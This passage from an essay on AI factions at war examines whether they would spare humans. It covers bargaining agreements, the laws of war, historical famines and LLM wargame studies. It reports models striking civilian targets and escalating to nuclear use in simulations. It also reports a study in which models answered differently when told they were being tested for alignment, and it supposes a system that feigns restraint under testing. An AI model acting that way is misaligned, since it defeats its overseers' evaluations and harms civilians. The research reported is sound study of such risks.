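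If both commissions played the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each would make its demand a quarter of the time, and they would go to war in one of every sixteen disputes on average. Under the agreement, the clash would happen instead of the war. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not rely on this calculation, because the agreement helps both countries whatever the chance of war.

AI systems could use the same method without armies or parliaments. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that bargain as hard as they otherwise would, but accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests a lottery for the disputed territory in place of the war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls such methods *renegotiation*, in which programs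 replace a wasteful result with one that is better for both.

The main difficulty is that the parties may demand more if conflict would be less destructive. If A knows that failed negotiations will lead only to a simulated war, it may demand 70 instead of 60. B can foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni thinks each side would have to prove that its demands do not depend on whether the other joins the agreement, which means showing how its program would have behaved in a situation that never arose. The parties might also fight over which agreement to adopt.

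Some disputes offer no harmless substitute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found that many more games allow an improvement if the players can also pay each other. In their version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash. The players agree that if neither swerves, a lottery will decide whether they really crash, and each then loses 2 on average, which works out to a crash about 42 per cent of the time. If the crash stood for the killing of hostages, the agreement would save them in more than half of these cases but not in all.

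DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems would probably use such agreements without prompting, but worries that earlier mistakes could rule them out. For example, if developers forbade an AI system to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when it was unable to reach a human to approve it. He also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

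Even a successful agreement between AI factions has to benefit only the factions, so any protection it gives humans is incidental. If two factions settled a dispute over an oilfield without fighting, people living nearby would be safe. But two factions indifferent to humans would also both gain by agreeing to spare each other's data centres and fight only with weapons that harm nobody but humans.

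## Whether AI factions would spare noncombatants

Two AI factions that agreed to spare only each other's machines would reverse *noncombatant immunity*, the norm that nobody may attack people who take no part in the fighting. Humans have long tried to limit war with this norm. Almost every government accepts it in principle, but many have broken it.

### The law on attacking civilians

The most detailed rules are in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts its central principle, distinction, as binding. The table applies three of the rules to a power station that supplies both a city and a rival's data centre.

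| Rule | What an attacker must do | At the power station |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives | Strike only if the station helps the rival's war effort |
| Proportionality | Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Count the hospital patients and the people without water |
| Precaution | Choose the target, time and weapon that do least harm, and warn civilians if possible | Cut the line to the data centre and leave the station alone |

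Dual-use objects have no separate legal status. A power station is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A rival AI faction's whole war effort would run on electricity, so an attacker could black out a city without breaking the rule of distinction. The protocol does forbid attacking farms and waterworks to deprive civilians of food or water.

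The law also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. American commanders have used limits on expected civilian deaths, above which a strike needs a superior's approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians needed approval from as high up as the defence secretary. A faction fighting for permanent control of the world could claim that almost any number of deaths was proportionate to what it stood to gain.

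Legal protection for civilians also gives defenders a reason to hide behind them. Israel maintains that Hamas has operated in and under civilian buildings in Gaza. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway suggested in *War Unbound* (2024) that Hamas might have done so because the law had put such buildings off limits to attack. An AI faction that expected its rival to respect the law might put servers in hospital basements.

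### Why armies comply

Researchers have studied reciprocity more than any other reason for restraint in war. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same and fears retaliation if it does not. In October 1942 Germany tied the hands of more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners, and Britain and Canada retaliated by tying the hands of German prisoners. The two Allies stopped in December, and Germany stopped the following year.

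The Geneva Conventions formally promise protection "in all circumstances", whether or not the enemy shows the same restraint. But according to the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), expectations of mutual restraint still shape what states and soldiers regard as fair. When Britain ratified the 1977 Additional Protocol I, it reserved a right to retaliate in kind if an enemy deliberately attacked its civilians.

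Punishment also matters, though more for soldiers than for leaders, because an army can court-martial its own troops but leaders who order atrocities rarely face trial unless they lose the war. Governments may also comply with the laws of war to keep their allies' trust, and elected leaders have to consider voters. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* tested the effect of voters with a survey experiment and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do so.

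Some soldiers think it is wrong to kill the defenceless, or want to be the kind of people who don't. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* gives the example of officers telling soldiers to treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different".

### Do the treaties work?

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow compared how well warring states followed the laws of war on issues including prisoners, poison gas and civilians. Democracies that had ratified the relevant treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference for non-democracies. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's. Compliance was worse where individual soldiers could break the rules on their own.

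*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) analysed the deliberate killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. The result was the same for democracies and for wars in which both sides had signed. Armies killed civilians when they expected this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production, and they killed more in long wars, wars of attrition and wars of conquest.

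The two findings could both be right, because a state can treat prisoners well and still bomb cities. In both studies, countries chose whether to sign treaties, so Morrow's law-abiding democracies might have behaved well without signing anything. The discouraging finding by Valentino and colleagues is more relevant to bystanders.

The motives that Valentino and colleagues identified would apply to an AI faction only if its rival cared about people or needed their labour.

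AI factions might control their forces better than human armies do. Morrow expects states to comply with a treaty "up to the limits of their control" when both sides have ratified it, according to a passage quoted in The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*. A faction that ran its weapons directly would have no frightened or vengeful soldiers to restrain, provided its own agents obeyed it. Such control would prevent many crimes by individuals, but not a bombing campaign or blockade that the faction itself had chosen.

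Morrow's book *Order within anarchy* reports that violations of the laws of war tend to happen early in a war. If AI systems finished a war within days, mutual restraint might not have time to develop.

### People who cannot hit back

Reciprocity protects civilians because each army wants its own civilians spared. Like mutual deterrence, it doesn't protect people whom neither side values. In a war between AI factions, humans would need a protector with its own reason to act: a faction that cared about them, a human government able to punish the attackers, or an outside power watching the war.

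An AI faction that cares about humans could get an indifferent rival to spare them by making their safety part of a wider agreement. Suppose A and B agree to spare both human cities and each other's chip factories, and any breach ends the whole agreement. If B would gain 10 by attacking through a city but lose 15 once its factories became targets, it would leave the city alone even if it cared nothing for the inhabitants. This works only if B believes that A would end the agreement over a city, even though doing so would expose A's own factories. If A were also indifferent to the inhabitants, it would overlook the breach.

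People could ask for a clause protecting noncombatants while the AI factions still needed humans, but the clause would last only if someone kept enforcing it afterwards.

An outside power, such as a third faction that refused to trade with anyone who killed civilians, could influence the warring factions only if they wanted something from it. Otherwise, a reputation for killing people would do them little harm, since indifferent factions might not mind the deaths, but those factions might mind a broken promise. If the warring factions had publicly promised to spare humans, one that broke its word would give others a reason to distrust its other promises.

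Punishment has a similar weakness. A losing faction that expected its rival to delete it would have nothing more to fear from a war crimes trial. Rival factions or human governments could instead promise to preserve any faction that had spared people, which would give even a losing side a reason to keep sparing them. They would have to make that promise credible well before the war ended.

Public opinion would restrain only a faction that still needed people's votes or labour.

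### Focal points

Goldstein argues that a war between AI systems and humanity would be hard to limit because the two sides lack shared *focal points*, solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. For example, if several people must all name the same positive whole number to win a prize, most say "one". Thomas Schelling thought limits in war often work this way. China and the United States fought in Korea without extending the war to each other's territory. Similarly, an island makes a better boundary than an arbitrary line on a plain.

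Goldstein presents the choice between limited and total war as a game. In this table, A's result comes first.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A well-known limit can raise that expectation enough to make restraint the better choice for both.

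Limits on harming noncombatants usually apply to both sides, so either can retaliate in kind. Goldstein points out that an AI opponent might have no civilians, cities or territory, and that biological weapons might not affect it. Humans would then have nothing similar to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians. He suggests creating symmetry, for example by giving AI systems territory or separating civilian AI systems from military ones. He also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which in his version would name the computing cluster an attacker would lose for destroying each human city.

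Much of this argument does not apply to two AI factions, which could have similar data centres, chip factories and power stations. Either could answer an attack on its data centres in kind, and a rule against striking them would be easy to understand. But these limits would protect machines, and there might be no people whom either faction wanted to protect. The lack of symmetry that worries Goldstein would then remain for humans.

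A focal point helps only if both sides prefer mutual restraint. Suppose two equal factions, A and B, are fighting over a prize worth 100, so each expects 50. If only one of them attacks through cities, it gains 10 at the other's expense. The human loss is 800 if one faction does this and 1,000 if both do. How much A must trust B to hold back itself depends on the weight A gives to human losses.

| Weight A gives to human losses | When A spares cities |
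|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.015 | If it thinks B is more than 78% likely to spare them |
| 0.02 | If it thinks B is more than 50% likely to spare them |
| 0.04 | If it thinks B is more than 8% likely to spare them |
| 0.06 | Always |

A shared understanding that cities are off limits could save people in the middle three rows. Wholly indifferent factions would recognise the limit and ignore it. Factions that care slightly about people therefore spare many more of them when a familiar rule makes each side confident that the other will spare cities too.

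### Norms learned from human writing

Current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including the Geneva Conventions, histories of atrocities and arguments about just war. They are nearly the opposite of the AI agents Goldstein worries engineers will create "from whole cloth", without the culture that helps humans limit their wars. If two AI factions had both learned from the same writing, the line between soldiers and civilians might be as obvious to both as it is to people.

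AI systems could also learn from human writing that attacking noncombatants is acceptable. That writing contains plenty of arguments for bombing cities, and Cold War strategists wrote at length about how to use nuclear weapons. Even AI systems that know the norm against attacking noncombatants might break it, as human governments have.

AI models generally know the rules of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 of them on military law and rules of engagement, and their average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. They also refuse most obvious requests to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations such as targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best refused over 98 per cent. But these requests were easy to recognise, and real ones might be disguised or split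 into small steps.

### How models behave in simulated wars

A 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues with simulated nations was an early test of how models act when nobody asks them an obvious legal question. Some models escalated and began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and the experiment measured escalation rather than whether they spared civilians.

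Drinkall adapted the design to study civilian targets. Six anonymous nations, all run by the same model, fought an air war for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions, including strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. The civilian targets were an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models.

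| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

A model that picked its actions at random would have made about 42 strikes of each kind per run, so all three models strongly avoided civilian targets, though they did not treat them as forbidden. They hit dual-use targets far more often, as an AI faction that followed the letter of the law might.

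The strikes became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall used three real attacks to estimate the deaths from striking each dual-use or civilian target, such as 10 for a power station and 210 for a hospital. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This resembles the finding by Valentino and colleagues that longer wars kill more civilians, although a simulated war of 14 turns is weak support for it.

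Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged the models to attack. The casualty figures are rough, and no human players faced the same choices. In a separate war game between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

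### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that player knew of the change.

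At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes, or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

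According to Payne's main account, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less severe choice to that level, although in some footnotes Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having chosen it.

The models differed in how they treated civilians. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike that it described as hitting military targets in the disputed territory and "explicitly avoiding population centers", but the game's accident rule turned the strike into all-out war. In another game, Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against its enemy's population centres unless the enemy stopped its operations. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training with human feedback, but he had no access to the training and cannot rule out other explanations.

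GPT-5.2 showed less restraint when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But it lost all four games without a deadline against the other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. It won six of the eight games with deadlines. A norm of restraint may therefore hold between two systems that share it but put either at a disadvantage against a system that does not.

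The results also count against focal points as a restraint. All three models treated first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, but they crossed it in almost every game. They seemed to treat total annihilation as the real limit. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

Payne acknowledges that the games were highly artificial. The states were fictional and the players were trying to win, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and some told the attacker that its opportunity might not come again. The 21 games were spread across seven scenarios, so the differences between models could partly reflect which scenarios they played.

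Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models, acting as advisers to real countries, gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about them. In the crisis scenarios, models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

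The two experiments are hard to compare, since models gave a single recommendation in one and faced an opponent in a long contest in the other. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The models may have been predicting what a country would do, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they would do as factions with goals of their own.

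Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's result that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese. This fits the idea that models absorb norms from their training text, but it also suggests that the norm against using nuclear weapons can weaken when the language changes.

### Testing whether restraint is real

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each either low or high, which made 32 combinations. Every model judged each combination ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

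The average willingness to start a war was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it, and willingness fell in all 20 models. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, and civilian deaths had the largest effect on those of the other three. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models.

However, the models were already concerned about civilians, and mentioning a test did not clearly increase that concern. After Chupilkin adjusted for the lower scores, doing so hardly changed the average effect of civilian deaths, but it sharply reduced the effects of success and domestic support.

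Chupilkin used one unusually blunt sentence, described casualties only as low or high, and did not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But a government that wanted to know whether an AI system would spare civilians would have to test it without revealing the purpose, and a rival faction would have to do the same before it could trust the system to hold back. In the table above, a system that weighted human losses at 0.04 during a test and 0.01 in a war would pass the test and then attack through cities whatever its rival did.

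## What total wars did to civilians and neutral countries

Human wars have killed millions of people neither side was trying to attack, mostly through hunger and disease. Few governments kept full records of these deaths, so estimates vary widely. The table gives commonly cited ranges for the two world wars and two counts for Bosnia.

| War | Military deaths | Civilian deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
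| First World War | 9–11 million | 6–13 million | 35–60% |
| Second World War | 21–25 million | 38–55 million | 60–72% |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 58,000–63,000 | 40,000–42,000 | About 40% |

Estimates of civilian deaths in the First World War vary mainly because some include the Armenian genocide and the famine and disease that followed the fighting in Russia and the Middle East, while others do not. Most tables leave out the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions, although troop movements helped to spread it. The largest gap in the records for the Second World War is in China.

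Some deaths can also be counted as either famine or military deaths. In a 2019 column for the economics site VoxEU, Ó Gráda put famine deaths in the occupied Soviet Union at about 7 million, including some 3 million prisoners of war whom other tables count as military deaths. He concluded that at least as many people died of famine in that war as soldiers died in the fighting. The famines he gives figures for total only 15 or 16 million deaths, so his conclusion requires a low count of soldiers killed or a higher count of famine deaths.

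His figures show more clearly that the famine victims lived mostly in occupied countries, in colonies such as Bengal and Java, and in parts of China and the Soviet Union. Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan all avoided famine during the war.

### Counting indirect deaths

*Indirect deaths* come from hunger, disease and lost services that a war causes without direct violence. No doctor can tell whether a particular child would have died of diarrhoea in peacetime, so researchers estimate the total from death rates:

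excess deaths = (observed death rate − expected death rate) × population × time

The observed death rate usually comes from surveying a sample of households about who has died. The expected rate is a judgement, and a small change in it can affect the estimated death toll more than anything in the survey. Suppose 2.2 people in every thousand die each month in a country of 10 million. The war is killing 84,000 people a year if the expected rate is 1.5, but 24,000 if it is 2.0.

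Estimates of deaths from the wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo depend heavily on the death rate expected without war. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated 5.4 million excess deaths from 1998 to 2007. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, argued that the expected rate should have been 2.0 deaths per 1,000 people per month instead of 1.5. That change alone cut the estimate for the period of the last three surveys from about 2.8 million to 0.9 million.

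Where several lists of the dead exist, researchers can compare them instead. If one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names are on both, the second list includes half the people on the first. It probably also includes about half of all the dead, which makes the total around 1,000, or 200 more than the 800 people on at least one list. This method, *capture–recapture*, gave the higher of the two Bosnian figures. It goes wrong if the lists are not independent, for example because both miss the same remote villages.

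Estimates of war deaths can differ widely, as they did for Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Roberts (2010), in *Lives and Statistics*, compared estimates for the same 40 months. Iraq Body Count, which records only known cases, listed 48,400 violent civilian deaths. A large household survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths, including fighters. A smaller survey, led by Gilbert Burnham and published in *The Lancet*, estimated about 600,000. The American Association for Public Opinion Research later censured Burnham for refusing to answer basic questions about his methods.

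The public health researcher Les Roberts argued in *Ensuring health statistics in conflict are evidence-based* (2010) that measurement difficulties mostly lead to underestimates. He was a co-author of the *Lancet* study, but his argument is reasonable for counts based on press reports, because reporters cannot cover every death. The 151,000 figure is the best supported of the three.

### The 90 per cent claim

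Many official documents have said that about 90 per cent of the victims of modern wars are civilians. Roberts, an international relations specialist at Oxford, traced the claim largely to a 1991 report from Uppsala University. The report counted 32 million victims of 36 conflicts, but about 5 million had died and the rest had fled their homes.

On the report's assumptions, just over 60 per cent of the dead, about 3 million people, were civilians. Counting the 27 million uprooted people as well raises the civilian share of all victims above 90 per cent. The back cover said that nine out of ten victims were civilians but did not mention that most of them were alive. In 1998 the United Nations Development Programme misreported this as a share of deaths, and in 2003 the European Union repeated the error in its security strategy.

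A second source, the annual reports of Ruth Leger Sivard, gave a similar figure for 1990. Roberts considers her numbers guesswork.

Civilians may have made up close to nine in ten deaths in some wars, such as those in which governments massacred their own people in Cambodia and Rwanda. The share was far lower in others, such as Sri Lanka's civil war, which almost certainly killed more fighters than civilians.

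The civilian share of deaths is an even poorer measure of the harm from a war between AI systems. If machines did all the fighting, every human victim would be a civilian, whether ten people died or a billion. The number of deaths and the share of the population that died are better measures.

### The carriers of East Africa

British and German forces fought in East Africa from 1914 to 1918. Roads were scarce and tsetse flies killed pack animals, so both armies forced Africans to carry their supplies. Most carriers had no choice and no stake in who won, though they were not strictly bystanders because they worked for an army.

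Britain conscripted most of its carriers. According to 1914-1918 Online's *Carrier Corps* (2015), they started on 5 rupees a month, while a dock worker in Mombasa earned about 30. By October 1917 the carriers had fewer than 13,000 hospital beds, mostly too far from the front to reach.

Hodges (1978), in *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914–1918*, thought that over 100,000 carriers must have died, and historians repeated the figure for decades. Hay and Burke (2025), in *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18*, found that Hodges had presumed dead 42,476 men whom the records list only as dead, deserted or missing.

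Hay and Burke, who work for the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, excluded recruits who had deserted or gone missing and calculated the death rate among the rest. In Kenya, 25,891 of the remaining 151,395 had died, or 17.1 per cent. They applied this rate to the 27,794 Kenyans who had deserted or gone missing, which added 4,753 deaths. Doing the same for the other territories under the main labour corps brought the number of added deaths to 19,312.

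One count puts the number of East Africans who died in British service at 88,285, about 83,000 of them carriers. It includes influenza deaths and deaths in units with no casualty records, and more than a third of the total is estimated rather than recorded. Men who deserted close to home probably survived more often than assumed, while those who got lost far from home probably died more often.

Very few carriers died in combat. In *Deaths and Statistics*, Hay and Burke (2026) have recovered the names of 3,422 carriers. Disease killed 3,066 of them, and 56 died in action or of wounds. The most common causes of death were dysentery and diarrhoea, which the authorities blamed on poor sanitation and contaminated food. The army also sent highlanders to the hot coast, where they caught malaria, and lowlanders to the uplands, where they caught pneumonia.

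Britain could have prevented many of these deaths. Oscar Watkins, the officer in charge of the carriers, blamed a surge in deaths in mid-1917 on campaigning through the rains, too few doctors and overstretched supply lines. The Kikuyu Mission Volunteers, a separate group led by missionaries, had a much lower death rate, though they served for less than a year. Germany could have ended the campaign by surrendering, but its commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, kept fighting, mainly to draw Allied troops away from Europe.

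The British army depended completely on its carriers, but this did little to protect individual men. Suppose better food and more doctors would cost 3 units of money per carrier and cut his risk of death from 17 to 7 per cent. An army that cared nothing for him would pay for them only if replacing him cost more than 30 units, and conscription made replacements cheap. An AI faction that needed human workers might treat them the same way if it could easily replace them.

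### Iran

Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in August 1941, although it had declared itself neutral. They wanted to use its railway, which ran from the Persian Gulf towards the Soviet Union, to supply the Soviet army. They took control of the railway and about half the country's lorries. Soviet officials also bought grain in Azerbaijan, the province that normally fed Tehran, and let very little of it reach the capital. The harvest of 1942 was poor, and refugees increased the demand for food.

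In July 1942, the American ambassador in London passed on the British Foreign Office's view of the food shortage in Iran. According to his telegram, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*, Iran normally grew enough of every staple except sugar. The Foreign Office blamed the shortage partly on transport and partly on the collapse of the administration after the invasion. The Allies had already imported more than 50,000 tons of wheat, and further shipments would take port and rail capacity from supplies for the Soviet Union. But the Foreign Office also wanted to prevent famine, both out of humanity and to keep order along the supply route.

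The British legation in Tehran was less willing to help. In a telegram that summer, *The Minister in Iran (Dreyfus) to the Secretary of State*, the American minister reported that the legation thought the imports so far were sufficient. In December the United States, Britain and Iran signed a food agreement. A few days later, crowds rioted over bread in Tehran, and the police shot some of them.

Supplies improved slowly. In 1943 Dreyfus called an allocation of 200 tons of wheat a day for Iranian civilians "woefully insufficient". The Soviet Union then announced, without consulting its allies, that it would send about 25,000 tons to Tehran from May. By 19 June the city had 10,367 tons in store, enough for six weeks, according to a British dispatch in the Qatar Digital Library's *PERSIA* file. At that rate of about 250 tons a day, the Soviet grain would have fed the city for over three months.

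The records are too weak to support a precise count of how many Iranians died, but deaths in the millions seem very unlikely. Ó Gráda thinks the toll was probably modest. Claims of 3 to 7 million deaths are based on American estimates that put the population at 15 million in 1941 and 10 to 12 million in 1944. Iran held no census until 1956, so the apparent fall may only reflect two poor guesses. A real fall of that size would mean that at least a fifth of the population disappeared, about four times the share that died in Greece.

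The occupiers could have prevented most of the hunger. In 1942 the Allies sent about 700,000 tons of supplies to the Soviet Union through Iran. Another 50,000 tons of wheat would have taken about 7 per cent of that capacity and fed half a million people half a kilo a day for 200 days. The Soviet Union could have helped without using any ships by letting more of Azerbaijan's grain go to Tehran.

### Greece and the relief agreement of 1942

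Germany, Italy and Bulgaria occupied Greece in the spring of 1941. The occupiers took food, fuel and vehicles, and Bulgaria cut off its zone, which included some of the best grain land, from the rest of the country. Greece had relied on imported wheat, but Britain was now blockading Greece along with the rest of occupied Europe. Famine struck Athens and the islands that winter.

Ó Gráda cites an estimate of about 300,000 deaths from the famine in Greece, or roughly 5 per cent of the population. According to *Some Effects of Famine on the Population of Greece*, the official registers cover only 72 per cent of the original population from January 1943.

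Either side could have saved most of these people. The occupiers could have left the harvest alone or brought in food, and Britain could have let food through. Each said the other was responsible. Britain argued that an occupying power must feed the people it rules, and that any food sent in would free other food for German troops. It also worried that if Germany could get the blockade lifted by letting Greeks starve, it might do the same in Belgium or Norway. A faces the same problem in the hostage game when a third faction is watching.

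Britain changed its policy for several reasons. Greece had fought on Britain's side, and the Greek government in exile pleaded for help. Greek emigrants in the United States formed the Greek War Relief Association and lobbied Washington. Small shipments from neutral Turkey had already shown that food could reach Greece.

In early 1942 Britain let 8,000 tons of wheat through its blockade to Greece, according to Time's *Hungriest Country*. Estiator's *How the Greek-Americans helped German-occupied Greece (Part II)* reports that Britain told Washington on 22 February that it would accept relief convoys. A Swedish ship, the *Sicilia*, left New York on 27 March with about 1,100 tonnes of food, roughly a kilo for each person in Athens and its port, Piraeus.

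A lasting arrangement took until late summer and autumn to set up. Canada gave the wheat, Sweden provided the ships, and Britain let them pass on condition that none of the food reached the occupiers, according to Greek City Times' *The forgotten history of Sweden's aid contribution to Greece during Axis occupation*. Germany and Italy also had to let the ships and food through. Swedish and Swiss representatives ran the operation in Greece, and Kazamias, in *Turks, Swedes and Famished Greeks*, credits it with saving thousands from starvation.

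The agreement worked because each side gave up very little. Britain relaxed a small part of its blockade, and neutral supervisors could check that the food went to Greeks. The occupiers gained a calmer country without having to feed it. Hionidou argues in *Famine and Death in Occupied Greece, 1941-1944* that almost everyone involved, including the British, also used food for propaganda.

Supervision could not fully solve the problem. If Greek farmers grew 100 units of food and the occupiers took 20, 30 units of relief would raise the Greeks' supply from 80 to 110. If the occupiers then took 40 units of the harvest, the Greeks would have only 90, even though all the relief food had reached them. Britain therefore depended partly on the occupiers' restraint, which was harder to observe than a delivery of flour.

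The relief shipments were also small. Canada was sending 13,000 tons of grain a month by October 1942, but a committee of Greek experts said Greece needed at least 35,000 tons of varied food, according to Papers Past's *THROUGHOUT EUROPE*. Shared among some 7 million Greeks, 13,000 tons would provide only about 60 grams, or 200 kilocalories, per person per day. If it all went to the million or so people in Athens and Piraeus, each would get about 430 grams a day, or nearly 1,500 kilocalories. Relief could therefore prevent mass starvation in the cities but could not feed the whole country.

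Its worst failing was delay. Regular shipments began about 16 months after the invasion, when the deadliest winter was over.

Greece was still an exception, as Britain allowed no other occupied country relief on this scale for most of the war. In the last weeks, Britain made a similar bargain with German commanders in the Netherlands, who let Allied bombers drop food to starving civilians.

### What raised and lowered the death toll

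In Greece and Iran, the loss of transport did as much damage as the loss of food. The Allies caused hunger in Tehran without having to empty Iran's granaries, because grain in other provinces could not reach the city without lorries. An AI faction that took over a country's vehicles, railways or computer networks could cause a similar shortage even if the farms were undamaged.

People who could leave had a better chance of surviving. Ó Gráda notes that wartime restrictions made it harder to flee hunger, though 2 to 3 million people still left the Chinese province of Henan, and many Greeks escaped from the islands. He also blames censorship, which kept the British public from knowing how bad things were in Bengal, and Stalin's secrecy, which stopped former allies from sending help after the war.

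Outside pressure worked when it came from someone whose help a belligerent needed. Britain depended on the United States, so American opinion influenced it. Hungry people could exert pressure themselves if they lived somewhere important to the war, as Iranians did along the supply route. The East African carriers had no government of their own and no foreign lobby, and Britain could replace whatever it lost when they died.

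Relief also needed some peace on the ground, even after the Germans had gone. When British troops and Greek communists fought each other in Athens in December 1944, over 90,000 tons of food and clothing sat in warehouses and on ships, according to Papers Past's *TRAGIC GREECE*.

A long occupation gives hunger and disease more time to kill. The Dutch famine of 1944–45 killed relatively few people, 15,000 to 25,000, partly because the war ended within months. But the invasions that led to the other two famines were short. Germany conquered mainland Greece in about three weeks, Britain and the Soviet Union overran Iran in a few days, and nearly all the bystander deaths came afterwards.

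### Where the comparison with AI factions fails

Several of the restraints in these cases came from needs and dangers that armies share with civilians, such as disease. The King's African Rifles, the main African regiment on the British side in East Africa, lost 3,039 men to disease and 1,198 in combat, so the army had its own reason to fight epidemics. A faction that ran on machines would not have that reason, and it might not need workers or public order either. Food relief for Greece also depended on neutral countries with ships to spare, and a war between AI systems might leave no neutral power able to send food.

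Other differences favour humans. Armies took grain to feed their soldiers, whereas machines would leave it alone unless they wanted the land. A faction with plenty of robots could also deliver food far more easily than the Allies could in 1942, when ships were scarce. Relief that took up 7 per cent of a belligerent's supply route might need almost none of such a faction's capacity.

AI systems might also fight more precisely than human armies, which would save people from explosions. That precision would not have helped much in Iran, where the railway was intact but the occupiers were using it for other purposes.

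A faster war would help civilians only if the winner then let food and power reach them again. In Greece and Iran, the victors had won quickly but were still fighting a larger war, and they put its needs ahead of the civilians' needs. An AI faction that defeated one rival while others remained would be in the same position.

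## What wars do to wildlife and ecosystems

Wild animals are a closer analogy than the Greeks or Iranians for people whom no AI faction values. Armies rarely fight over them, nobody represents them at peace talks, and many live where wars take place. The analogy is imperfect because soldiers want some animals for meat or ivory.

Daskin and Pringle (2022) concluded in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* that wars usually increase both hunting and land clearing, with some striking exceptions. They began with the idea that war could harm wildlife and ecosystems by increasing hunting, because people are hungry and nobody enforces the law, but help them by reducing clearing, because people flee and the economy slows.

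### Large mammals in Africa

The same two ecologists had published the first continent-wide measurement in 2018. Joshua Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for species of large plant-eating mammals that someone had counted in at least two years between 1946 and 2010. He found 253 populations of 36 species, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries, according to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018).

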